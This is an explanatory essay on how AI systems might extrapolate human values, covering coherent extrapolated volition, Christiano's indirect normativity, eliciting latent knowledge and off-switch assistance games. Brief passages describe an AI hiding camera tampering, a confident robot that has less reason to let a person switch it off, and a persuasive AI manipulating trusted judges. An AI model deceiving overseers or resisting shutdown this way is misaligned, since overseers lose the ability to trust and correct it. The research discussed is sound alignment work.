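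The programme is mostly a plan, and Armstrong is seeking funding for it, probably as a business. He admits it would be dangerous. He sees no way to give an AI the ability to extend values without also making it better at extending its knowledge, and therefore more capable in general.

### The plucked chicken

Armstrong adapted an old story to show what current models lack. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken and called it a man. In the version Armstrong gave the language model Claude Fable 5, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that he isn't a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the definition.

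Claude sided with the second listener. It recognised the resemblance to the story of Diogenes and said the first listener should have brought a plucked bird, but it never considered whether the fellow might be one. Armstrong concludes that Claude reasoned well from the description it had, but didn't check whether that description left out the most important fact.

This is one model's answer to one trick question. "Fellow" usually means a person, as Armstrong concedes, and he doesn't report asking any people, many of whom would probably have made the same mistake. The weakness he has in mind would still be serious if it were common, because even an accurate description can change the AI's verdict by what it leaves out. The AI may approve switching off the machine if a relative describes the paused patient as "a body with no pulse and no brain activity", but it will not if she describes him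 as "asleep until March".

One reader objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. An AI with a camera and a program that described the scene might have no trouble. Armstrong accepted that this could solve the chicken problem but expected the descriptions to fail in some other unfamiliar scene. He acknowledged that optimists can read the evidence as models failing less and less, while he reads it as engineers fixing one failure after another without removing the cause.

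Another reader argued that language models may already have what Armstrong wants to build. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about what to do in strange situations. On this view their values should extend about as far as people's do, and they should become uncertain in roughly the cases where people would have to stop and think. The reader added that later training could spoil this.

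If that reader is right, the hospital's AI may already be able to predict what most people would say about a paused patient. Armstrong answers that the AI might not act on that prediction. It could correctly predict that the staff would be horrified to lose the patient, yet switch off the machine because he still counted as dead under its goal. Armstrong therefore wants the extended values to be part of the AI's goals from the start.

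### Tests of language models on unfamiliar moral cases

Systematic studies give a mixed picture. Several use the Moral Machine, a website that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models agreed more closely with people's overall preferences, and that the improvement followed a regular mathematical curve. This supports the view that models absorb human values as they learn.

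But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which models turned people's mild preferences into nearly absolute ones. For example, if 60% of people would spare the younger of two pedestrians, a model might always spare the younger one, which matches the majority but doesn't reflect the other 40%. This finding counts against the claim that models become uncertain where people do. Models' judgments also matched people's well in some languages and poorly in others.

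Agreement with people's verdicts may not show good reasoning either. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes MoReBench, which scores a model's written reasoning. Experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether the reasoning includes a particular consideration. Larger models did not reliably do better, and models tended to favour particular moral theories. So size seems to help a model reach the popular answer more than it helps it identify what matters in a case, and identifying what matters is closer to Armstrong's second step.

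Training can make a model apply one moral theory more consistently. *MoralReason* (2025) started from 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios and trained models to reason according to a chosen theory. On scenarios the models had not seen, a score for agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, and by 0.450 for deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. This shows that a model can learn to apply a theory to new cases, but the researchers chose the theory, and the hospital would still have to decide which one its AI should apply to the paused patient.

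None of these tests is much like the problem of the paused patient. A crash between a car and five pedestrians is unusual, but everyone knows what a car, a pedestrian and a death are. The Moral Machine's results are also well known, so models may have been trained on text about them. A better test would use cases where features of a concept that usually occur together no longer do. It would describe each case in several equally accurate ways, some of which omit something important. It would also give people the same descriptions and check whether models hesitate, ask for details or contradict themselves where people do.

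### Why "human-like" and not just correct

Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that extending concepts to unfamiliar cases is a large part of philosophy. The familiar cases serve as the philosopher's training data, and the unfamiliar ones are out of distribution. She proposes an analysis, such as "death is the permanent end of brain activity", and tries it on odd cases. If it implies something absurd about a case, she may change the analysis or, if the analysis is attractive enough, give up her first reaction to the case instead. She continues until her principles and reactions fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

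An AI will have to extend concepts like this when it faces decisions unlike any that people have made, sometimes without being able to ask them. Carlsmith argues that it must be both able and disposed to do so in ways people would endorse on reflection. He expects very advanced systems to have the ability eventually, so he worries more about the disposition.

He asks for "human-like" philosophy because there may be no correct answer to aim for. His example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral practice doesn't clearly settle this, and people who start from the same values could refine them differently and reach different verdicts. They may still care that their values are extended in their own way, even if they can't say what that way is. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics, where any intelligent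 being might reach the same results.

An AI's version of a human value wouldn't have to be exact. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a slightly inhuman relative of honesty, and extends it to new cases in a slightly inhuman way. This AI could still behave honestly wherever it matters. The feature that makes a case odd can also make it matter less. If a patient wakes after a year's pause, most of what makes death terrible never happened to him, so the hospital may not need to decide whether he was dead during that year. Carlsmith also thinks people can postpone some of these questions.

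He makes an exception for manipulation. People have only a rough idea of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and an AI that could predict their reactions precisely would meet borderline cases all the time. It might predict that a family will agree to a pause if it says "asleep" and refuse if it says "no brain activity". Asking the family which wording is fair doesn't solve the problem, because the AI has to word that question too.

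Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) is more hopeful, partly because an AI could plausibly imitate whatever enables people to know things about philosophy. Carlsmith would start similarly, by training systems on good examples of people extending a concept to a real case. But he notes that ethics has no experimental results to check the answers against. A critic replied that people's ratings would not be a safe guide for a system much better than people at finding arguments they rate highly. The critic added that much human philosophy must be mistaken, since philosophers contradict one another. An AI would then have to impose one tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce them all, and neither seems acceptable.

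### When two people extend the same value differently

Hanna and her brother Idris have buried their mother and four grandparents, and they never disagreed about whether someone was dead. Now the hospital has copied their father's mind in a process that destroyed his brain, and the copy is asking about his tomatoes. Hanna thinks he survived, but Idris thinks he died and that a machine has his memories.

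Hanna and Idris may have cared about different things all along. Perhaps Hanna minded losing a person's company and character, while Idris minded that this particular man would never wake up. Ordinary deaths involve both losses, so their past judgments couldn't reveal the difference, just as Nadia's dinners couldn't show whether she wanted pleasure or company. If so, there was already a fact about what each of them valued, and careful questions might have uncovered it earlier.

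It is also possible that neither Hanna nor Idris had a settled view until the copy spoke. In the earlier *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines a company run by an AI that makes semi-sentient teddy bears partly from cloned human brain tissue. He finds that he could end up for or against it, and suspects that much would depend on which analogy came to mind first. Idris might have agreed with Hanna if somebody had compared copying a mind to moving house, and Hanna might have agreed with Idris if somebody had compared it to making a twin and shooting the original. In that case, even a complete record of their earlier opinions would not show which of them had extended the old value correctly. As Carlsmith notes, it isn't always clear whether two people like this began with different concepts or extended the same concept differently.

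A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can answer that one of them may be wrong. Carlsmith leaves this possibility open. But the realist still needs a way to find out which of them is wrong, and the AI would have to convince the other one.

Armstrong accepts that human values have no "true essence" for an AI to find, but he thinks people can still tell better extensions of those values from much worse ones. Hanna and Idris would both be appalled if an AI prevented every death in the hospital by pausing all the patients forever. They would also object if it took a paused patient's kidneys on the grounds that his brain had stopped. An AI that avoided such mistakes would be much safer than one that followed its old definition of death, even if it could not settle the argument about their father.

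An assistant that works only for Hanna can treat the copy as her father, and one that works only for Idris can help him arrange a funeral. But the hospital has to decide whether to issue a death certificate, and it can't work out the answer from the family's earlier judgments about death.

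## How have researchers proposed that an AI should extrapolate human values?

Some researchers have proposed giving a powerful AI the goal of doing whatever people would want if they had learned more and thought for longer. The AI would have to work out what that is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach *indirect normativity*. It is meant to avoid giving an AI a fixed rule that people might later regret. For example, Hanna and Idris's hospital could end the argument about their father with a rule such as "a copied mind counts as the patient". If the staff regretted the rule after ten years of living with copies, an AI that had taken it as a fixed goal would still go on applying it.

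### The trouble with a list

Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* against giving an AI a list of what people value now instead of having it extrapolate their values. He thought any such list would leave too much out. He described what a person cares about as a sum of hundreds of parts. If programmers copied only ten of them into an AI, it would disregard the rest, and it might keep everyone safe by taking away their freedom. A longer list would help only somewhat. Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena that begins with life, health, pleasure and happiness, has another 25 items and is still incomplete.

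A list can also contain mistakes. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks would have told such an AI to aim for glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants would have been unable to change that goal. Yudkowsky thought people today might be making errors just as serious, possibly including keeping chimpanzees in cages.

Language models have weakened the first argument since 2004. A current model told to keep people safe will usually understand that this doesn't mean locking them up. The second argument is as strong as ever, but it mainly supports being able to correct an AI's values later, which people could also do with a list they could amend, as they amend a constitution. So the case for extrapolation has to be that it would find mistakes people wouldn't find in time by themselves.

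### What coherent extrapolated volition asks for

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but not his *volition*, which is Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Fred lacks only one fact in that example. In a harder case, he has decided to kill Steve. He says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

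Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive. In outline, the AI would go through these steps:

1. It models each living person, perhaps from a complete reading of the brain.
2. It works out what each would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".
3. It includes the influence people would have on one another as they learned and changed, because nobody develops alone in a padded cell.
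4. It estimates how reliable each result is and looks for wishes that people share.
5. It acts on the shared wishes and leaves other matters alone.
6. It asks what these extrapolated people would want to put in place of the whole procedure, and switches to that.

The last step makes CEV a starting point, because people's extrapolated wishes might be to replace it with a legislature, a different kind of AI or nothing.

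For the fourth step, Yudkowsky used three measures he called ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability. If the AI can predict only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, the result would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. Sparing Steve is a medium-distance volition. At a long distance, Fred would find the result incomprehensible rather than outrageous or annoying, much as Joe found galaxy Joe's mirrors.

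### Five people and two questions

Suppose an AI extrapolates each of five people 100 times, varying things it can't predict, such as the order in which they hear arguments. It wants to know whether they would want the oceans to stay alive, and whether they would want a world in which nobody sleeps. These invented figures show how many times out of 100 each person ends up saying yes:

| | Living oceans | A world without sleep |
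|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 99 | 90 |
| Nadia | 98 | 15 |
| Miriam | 100 | 50 |
| Hanna | 97 | 70 |
| Idris | 99 | 30 |

On the oceans, each person's answer hardly varies, and all five agree. They would also accept the reasons today, so the distance is short. The AI would therefore protect the oceans.

Ruth and Nadia are each fairly predictable on sleep but want opposite things. Miriam shows spread, because she could go either way. Idris is muddled, because he would miss sleep if he lost it and resent the wasted hours if he kept it. The average is 51, but the AI would leave sleep alone and keep both possibilities open until people had decided for themselves, rather than treat the average as a narrow majority for abolishing sleep.

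Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to require less agreement for preventing something than for bringing it about. Suppose, for example, that our very distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. This would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

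This caution is appealing, but some actions are hard to classify. A cure for ageing, for example, would both prevent deaths and redesign human life. Yudkowsky based the distinction on how narrow a range of possible futures the AI rules out or steers towards, so the AI would need some way to measure those ranges.

He also had second thoughts within two days of writing the rules. He worried that if the AI needed wide agreement before changing anything, the programmers' first attempt would be too hard to replace. He decided that the rules about agreement, the most cautious part of CEV, described a pleasant world to live in and might not belong in the starting procedure. He left them in the essay to show that he was still working on the problem.

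### What Yudkowsky said later

The Arbital account keeps the central rule that an AI should act where people's extrapolated values mostly agree and stay out where they don't. Nearly all people might agree, however far their values are extrapolated, that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, and still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should also be able to help someone whose preferences are circular, such as a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. It could offer all three at once, explain the circle and ask again, or just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.

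If people's wishes failed to agree on anything, even on avoiding the paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect the method of extrapolation. That is reasonable for such a strange result, but if a project kept changing its method until the wishes agreed, the agreement would prove little. The Arbital account concedes that if programmers went through a dozen versions, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

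Yudkowsky no longer presents CEV as a goal for anyone's first attempt at a very powerful AI. According to Arbital, the first such system should carry out some limited task. People could agree in advance to try CEV afterwards, if they were extremely confident that they could give an AI such a complicated goal. He was more pessimistic in *AGI Ruin* (2022), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he contrasted an AI that follows CEV, and so needs no human control, with one that doesn't share all our values but accepts correction. He called both approaches unworkable, and CEV even more so because what the AI would have to learn is "far out of reach for our first try".

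### Whose wishes count

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts from the values of everyone now alive. Yudkowsky arrived at this starting point by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming such an AI and honestly wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side would adopt the other's values, but each could advise the other to include the whole world and to allow for the possibility of being wrong.

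He rejected the idea of giving each person a separate AI, partly because the programmers would then have to permanently set the rules for how people affect one another. Another problem was that nothing in a six-month-old baby's mind yet aims at becoming an adult, so an AI that extrapolated the baby alone might turn it into something very clever that never became human.

The wishes of animals and the dead are not extrapolated directly. Arbital argues that if people would care about animals after reflection, people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway, and if they wouldn't, the programmers have no better authority to appeal to. Extrapolated animals might also want dreadful things. Like animals, the family at the poisoned well three hundred years from now would count only as much as living people would come to care about them.

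Another reason to include everyone alive today, and no one else, is that they are the people who might otherwise fight over the AI. A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that this would work. Rich people could demand weight in proportion to their present influence, and parents of large families could demand weight for future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so they seem a poor way to win those people's cooperation.

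The method of combining wishes can fail too. In one version of Bostrom's parliament, the members bargain knowing that if they reach no deal, one of them, picked at random, becomes dictator. A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing what a small cruel minority could do with this. Suppose 99% of members would create a world worth 1 to everyone, and 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. Without a deal, a member of the majority can expect

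0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty universe would be worth 0, so the majority would do better to hand over the entire future in exchange for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably clever enough to implement CEV.

### Whether anyone can check the answer

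Programmers could look at the predicted outcome before letting the AI act, but a good outcome might horrify them. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Some would have welcomed the end of slavery, but he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. If the programmers could edit whatever shocked them, they would again be imposing their own values, but if nobody looked at the outcome first, a programming error might destroy everything.

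He considered appointing a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. This removes the temptation to edit the outcome. But a Last Judge from 1800 might well have rejected the world of 2000. The judge must be able to tell a shocking improvement from a disaster, and people wanted the extrapolation largely because they have trouble doing that themselves.

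Arbital describes a more elaborate check, aimed at the possibility that most people, even after reflection, would be happy to own artificial people as slaves:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone and works out what they would jointly want.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, who can only accept or reject the result.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever in them would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
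4. The extrapolated contributors vote again. If they still say no, the AI shuts down.

This protects against a cruel majority, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. It protects less well against a faulty method, because the same method produces the voters. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* objects that a whole family of such schemes, including reflective equilibrium, use self-referential tests of convergence. The process is complete when the values it has produced are acceptable by their own standards, a test that Paul's vampires would pass. MIRI's essay points out that mistakes in ordinary beliefs eventually lead to wrong predictions, but nothing comparable happens to a system that has settled on the wrong values.

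### One person with unlimited time

CEV leaves the extrapolation as "something complicated" for others to fill in. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state precisely what an AI should estimate. He later described the two main ideas in a reply on the discussion page *What is paul-boxing?*. The first is to model one real person by finding the simplest model that fits a record of what she has perceived and done. The second is to ask what that person would do in a favourable environment, with powerful computers and as much time as she needs. Whatever goal she settles on becomes the AI's goal.

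Nobody has to run this reflection. The AI estimates where it would end, as a chess player can judge that a position is winning without playing out every line. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the general idea as a formula:

U(w) = how good I would judge the world *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI then takes the action *a* with the highest expected value of U(w) given do(a), where "do" means the same as it did for Miriam's vaccine.

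Suppose the person is Ruth, and the AI must choose between keeping sleep and abolishing it. The AI is sure that after reflection she would rate the present arrangement at 6 out of 10. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she would rate a world without sleep at 8, and a 30% chance that she would rate it at 2. The expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, which is higher than 6, so the AI abolishes sleep. Under CEV, the same uncertainty would count as spread and give the AI a reason to hold back. Here the AI only averages over it, unless the reflecting Ruth thinks of this and writes some caution into the goal.

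Christiano claimed that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution.

Christiano's more precise proposal also requires choices that a vaguer one can put off. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post, objects that its technical details hide value judgments. Someone has to choose the person, and then decide what she can see and touch while she thinks. Over hundreds of years of imagined reflection, small choices like these could change her conclusions. For example, she might arrive at different ethics in a room full of books than in a garden full of children.

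In the same reply on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano called the first half of the scheme, the model of a person's behaviour, mostly superseded. He also argued that a description of a human mind should never directly define value. It should only help to point an AI at an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", with advice like "when the time comes, ask people". An imperfect description does less damage when used this way, because people can supply what it leaves out.

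### A chain of trusted judges

The person reflecting in the 2012 proposal is in a situation unlike any a real person has been in, so an AI would have little evidence about what she would do. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, suggests an approach that stays closer to ordinary life.

The report is mainly about honesty. Suppose an AI predicts what cameras will show if people follow a certain plan, and the pictures look wonderful. The AI may also have worked out that the plan involves tampering with the cameras. The problem is how to train the AI to report what it knows about events off screen. Researchers are still defining this problem. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) aim to do so formally, using diagrams of what causes what in an AI's training environment.

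If people could get honest answers, the report proposes, they could use them to value futures they don't understand. Ruth can't judge a plan by the world it will produce in two hundred years. But she can judge whether next year's Ruth will be safe, well informed and trustworthy. The method builds on this:

1. Ruth considers the people who might exist in the near future if the AI keeps her safe, including later versions of herself, and says whom she would trust to judge for her.
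2. Those people choose whom they would trust in turn.
3. This continues for many rounds.
4. People late in the chain understand the distant future well enough to judge it, and the AI uses its prediction of their verdict to value that future today.

People already live somewhat like this when they leave next year's decisions to their future selves. But a chain can go wrong in at least two ways. One is that a judge trusts somebody whom a persuasive AI has quietly manipulated. If each judge has a 2% chance of making this mistake, a chain of 50 links has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of avoiding it. Honest reports about cameras would not prevent this, because a persuasive AI can change someone's mind without touching a camera.

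The chain can also drift when nobody makes an obvious mistake. Say that Ruth gives privacy a weight of 80 out of 100 and would trust anyone whose weight is within 2 points of hers. Her successors apply the same rule, and each judge chooses someone whose weight is 2 points lower. After 30 choices, the weight is 20. Each judge approved of the next, but the last is, in Yudkowsky's terms, a long distance from Ruth, and she would never have chosen them.

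We can't tell from the numbers alone whether this is a failure. Perhaps people wanted privacy because their neighbours were cruel, and the neighbours have become kind. Or perhaps each generation got used to a little more surveillance. Ruth could ask the AI to explain each step where the weight fell, and some explanations might convince her. But if she can reject the whole chain whenever she isn't convinced, she becomes a Last Judge, with the same risk of refusing an improvement she can't yet appreciate.

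A commenter on *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the report, also worried that an AI might satisfy and lock in values that people have but wish they didn't. Some people, for example, want to hurt others to get ahead. CEV deals with this explicitly by asking what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be, which is why Fred's volition spares Steve. A chain of judges deals with it only if people choose successors who are better than themselves, and an ambitious man who enjoys crushing his rivals might choose someone just like him.

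### Telling a language model to do it

Language models make this simpler, since a developer can state the goal in words. Trott, in *Alignment*, proposes giving a very capable language model the goal of doing what some person X, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted it to do. X is the person as she was before the AI became superhuman, so the AI gains nothing by changing her mind later. Trott argues that the smarter the system became, the better it would understand what the sentence means, and that it would not turn everyone into paperclips because X would not have wanted that.

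One reader replied that a model trained only to predict text will produce whatever would probably follow the sentence on the internet, rather than do what the sentence asks. If it reads the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", it will write fiction, because such titles introduce fiction. If it is asked for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant, it will invent them, because nobody has real ones. Existing accounts of what a wise superhuman AI would do are also invented.

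Developers now give chatbots further training to follow instructions, so the objection doesn't apply to them in quite this form. But another reader pointed out that after stating a goal, developers still have to build a machine that pursues it faithfully and make sure the machine is good at working out what the person would have wanted. The digital twins tended to fall back on the model's generic answers, which gives some reason to doubt that a model would be good at this. A model told to do what Ruth would have wanted might instead do what a typical user would have wanted, and explain it in Ruth's style.

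Trott's instruction also doesn't cover cases where careful thought could lead X to several different conclusions. A developer could borrow from CEV by having the model predict X's verdict many times, with the arguments in a different order each time, and treating disagreement among the predictions as spread. This would show how stable the model's predictions are, but stable predictions can still be wrong.

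Trott expects whoever builds the AI to decide who X should be, with investors probably having a say. He would include other people he respects, to guard against his own mistakes. That group is far smaller than everyone alive, whom Yudkowsky would include. The choice would matter little only if most people reached similar conclusions on reflection.

### Would people's reflections converge?

*What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the assumption that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) makes about a single person, which is that their values would converge to some utility function if they had the right time and resources for reflection. This could be true of two people even if they ended up with completely different values. CEV also needs enough agreement between people for an AI to act on.

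A comment on Trott's post collects objections to both claims. A person's mood when she first hears an argument may affect which arguments she comes to trust. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such proposals, argued that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so an AI can't discover her "true" values by placing simulated copies of her in various environments. Richard Ngo wrote that "there is no canonical way" to scale a human up. A designer could improve Ruth's memory first or her sympathy first, and nothing about Ruth determines which order is right.

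In an essay that the same comment describes, Carlsmith doubts that people's similarities would keep them in agreement if they pursued their values to extremes. Having similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings may explain why people get on as well as they do now. Nadia's case shows how their values could still diverge. In ordinary life, someone who cares slightly more about pleasure will live much like someone who cares slightly more about company. Given the power to redesign the world, one might fill it with solitary bliss and the other with difficult friendships. Carlsmith thinks it possible that, after enough reflection, most people would be to one another roughly what an AI obsessed with paperclips would be to all of us. His 2026 example of experiments on pigs is a milder version of the same point.

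Two replies to the comment accept much of this but still defend something like CEV. One reader agreed that human values depend on the path a person takes, so CEV couldn't produce a single best answer, but argued that there may be many possible worlds that people as a whole would love, and that picking one at random would still be a very good result. This is a fair answer if the disagreement is between several good worlds, as it may be with sleep, but not if what one person reaches by reflection is terrible for everyone else, which is the case that worries Carlsmith.

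The other reader suggested stopping early. If a person became twice as intelligent, thought for ten times as long and had ten times as much information, her values might move in a fairly predictable direction, even if unlimited reflection would never settle on one answer. The reader compared this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many separate hollows at the bottom. A person can walk downhill for a long time before having to choose a hollow. An AI that stopped before that point would stay closer to Yudkowsky's medium distance, where people could still come to understand the reasons.

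Nobody has observed anything close to this much reflection. The deliberative polls lasted a weekend and changed most opinions slightly, if at all. Philosophers have thought for much longer and still disagree, but they have had ordinary memories and at most a few decades each. Both results are compatible with people eventually agreeing and with them disagreeing much more.

If reflection leads people to agree only about disasters, how each procedure handles the remaining disagreements matters a great deal. When the hospital asks whether to issue a death certificate for Hanna and Idris's father, an AI following CEV might find no agreement and leave the decision to the hospital. An AI whose goal came from Hanna's reflection alone might refuse the certificate, and one whose goal came from Idris's might sign it, with neither AI finding any reason for doubt.

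## When should an AI extrapolate, ask or wait?

Each of these AIs would work out an answer about the father and act on it. An AI could instead stay uncertain about what people value, keep consulting them, and avoid doing anything they can't undo. The hospital's AI might keep the copy running, leave the certificate unsigned and ask the family again in a month. This approach wouldn't require a theory of ideal reflection. But the family would have to be able to judge the outcome when the AI asked them, and by then the AI might already have changed how they judge it.

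### Why an uncertain AI would accept correction

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. Assistance games express this idea mathematically. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues describe the basic version, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). A robot acts on behalf of a person but doesn't know at first how much she values different things. They share a goal, but only she knows what it is, so she has a reason to teach the robot, perhaps by folding one shirt slowly, and the robot has a reason to watch and ask.

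Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a game of this kind to work out when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, and it can do one of three things:

1. Act at once, which yields U.
2. Switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. Propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

If she allows every action that is good for her and stops every bad one, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. More generally, the robot's incentive to wait is

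Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. A robot that is certain about U has nothing to learn from her, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason not to leave the decision to her. The robot also has to treat her decision as evidence. If it regarded the off switch as a random event, like lightning, waiting would gain it nothing.

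In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher found a similar reason for caution when they considered whether to develop a wild area that nobody could restore afterwards. If a planner expects to learn more about what the area is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Building now may therefore be a mistake even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, and even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*.

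### A treatment that ends sleep

Suppose Ruth's assistant has found a treatment that would permanently end her need for sleep. It estimates a 70% chance that this would be good for her, worth +10, and a 30% chance that it would be bad, worth −50. Leaving her as she is scores 0. Giving her the treatment without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, so the assistant should not do it. (It would also be an assault, which the numbers leave out.)

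Asking costs 1 in time and worry. If Ruth judges rightly with probability *q*, and the assistant does as she says, asking is worth

0.7 × q × 10 + 0.3 × (1 − q) × (−50) − 1 = 22q − 16

| How often Ruth judges rightly | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| Always | 6 |
| 90% of the time | 3.8 |
| About 73% of the time | 0 |
| 60% of the time | −2.8 |

If Ruth judges the outcome correctly less than about 73% of the time, the assistant should leave things alone. So asking her helps only if she can judge the outcome, which is doubtful when it is unfamiliar. She has never lived without sleep, and the healthy people who imagined life on dialysis were badly wrong about it.

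The assistant also has to estimate how good her judgment is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a robot that is unsure of a person's tastes and of how rational she is, and learns about both from a set of her preferences. But if those preferences concern holidays and bedtimes, they may show little about how well she can judge a life without nights.

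Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did consider people who make mistakes, using a version of the formula for Ruth's books and videos, in which people choose better options more often. If Ruth accepts a treatment worth +10 to her about 73% of the time, the formula implies that she accepts one worth −50 less than 1% of the time. So in this model, people rarely make serious mistakes. That is plausible for choices between familiar products, but someone who can't picture an outcome may be just as likely to misjudge it when it would be a disaster.

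An AI that is confident and doubts the person's judgment may not ask. If the assistant became 90% sure that the treatment would be good, giving it without asking would score 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. Asking Ruth would score only 2.4 if she is right 60% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this reasoning for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. It is much less acceptable when an adult is deciding about her own body. The assistant's 90% estimate might also be wrong, in which case it needs Ruth to correct it.

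Designers can't solve this just by making an AI extremely unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence becomes ineffective, and that the problem gets worse when it has more actions to choose from. An assistant with a thousand possible plans and no idea which Ruth would like can't even pick a sensible one to propose.

A reversible trial may work better than either asking or acting. Suppose a pill has the same effect as the treatment but wears off after a month. If running the trial lowers the value by 2 and Ruth then judges correctly 95% of the time, the trial is worth 22 × 0.95 − 15 − 2 = 3.9, compared with −2.8 for asking her today, when she would be right 60% of the time. Arrow and Fisher had this kind of gain in mind. However, a month might not show what ten years would be like, and some choices, such as parenthood, can't be tried for a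 month.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

Researchers usually assume that the person in an assistance game already knows what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines the games this way. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, dropped this assumption. In their game, a person can try the same few options many times, and learns how good each one is only from the results. Each round goes like this:

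1. She asks for an option.
2. The robot carries out that option or a different one.
3. She sees how good the result is, but the robot sees only what she asks for next.

Suppose a robot is helping a woman organise her desk. She tries a standing desk once, on a day when her back hurts, and goes back to sitting. If the robot assumes that she knows her own preferences and always sets up whatever she has asked for most often, she may never learn that she would have liked standing. Chan and colleagues proved that this mistake can be permanent. A robot that knows she is still learning can occasionally set up the standing desk again and watch whether she starts asking for it. With enough repetition, they will almost always end up choosing the best option, provided that she most often asks for the option that has worked best so far.

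They also found that a worse learner can be easier to help. Someone who repeats an option after every good result and switches after every bad one learns poorly alone. But her next request shows the robot exactly how the last attempt went, so when each result is either good or bad, together they can do as well as the best possible learner. An assistant may therefore need a person's honest reaction to each result more than her considered judgment.

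This approach suits desks, meals and perhaps working hours, where a bad attempt does little harm, but not a permanent treatment. Chan and colleagues also assume that each option's value to Ruth stays the same, whereas living without sleep might change what she enjoys.

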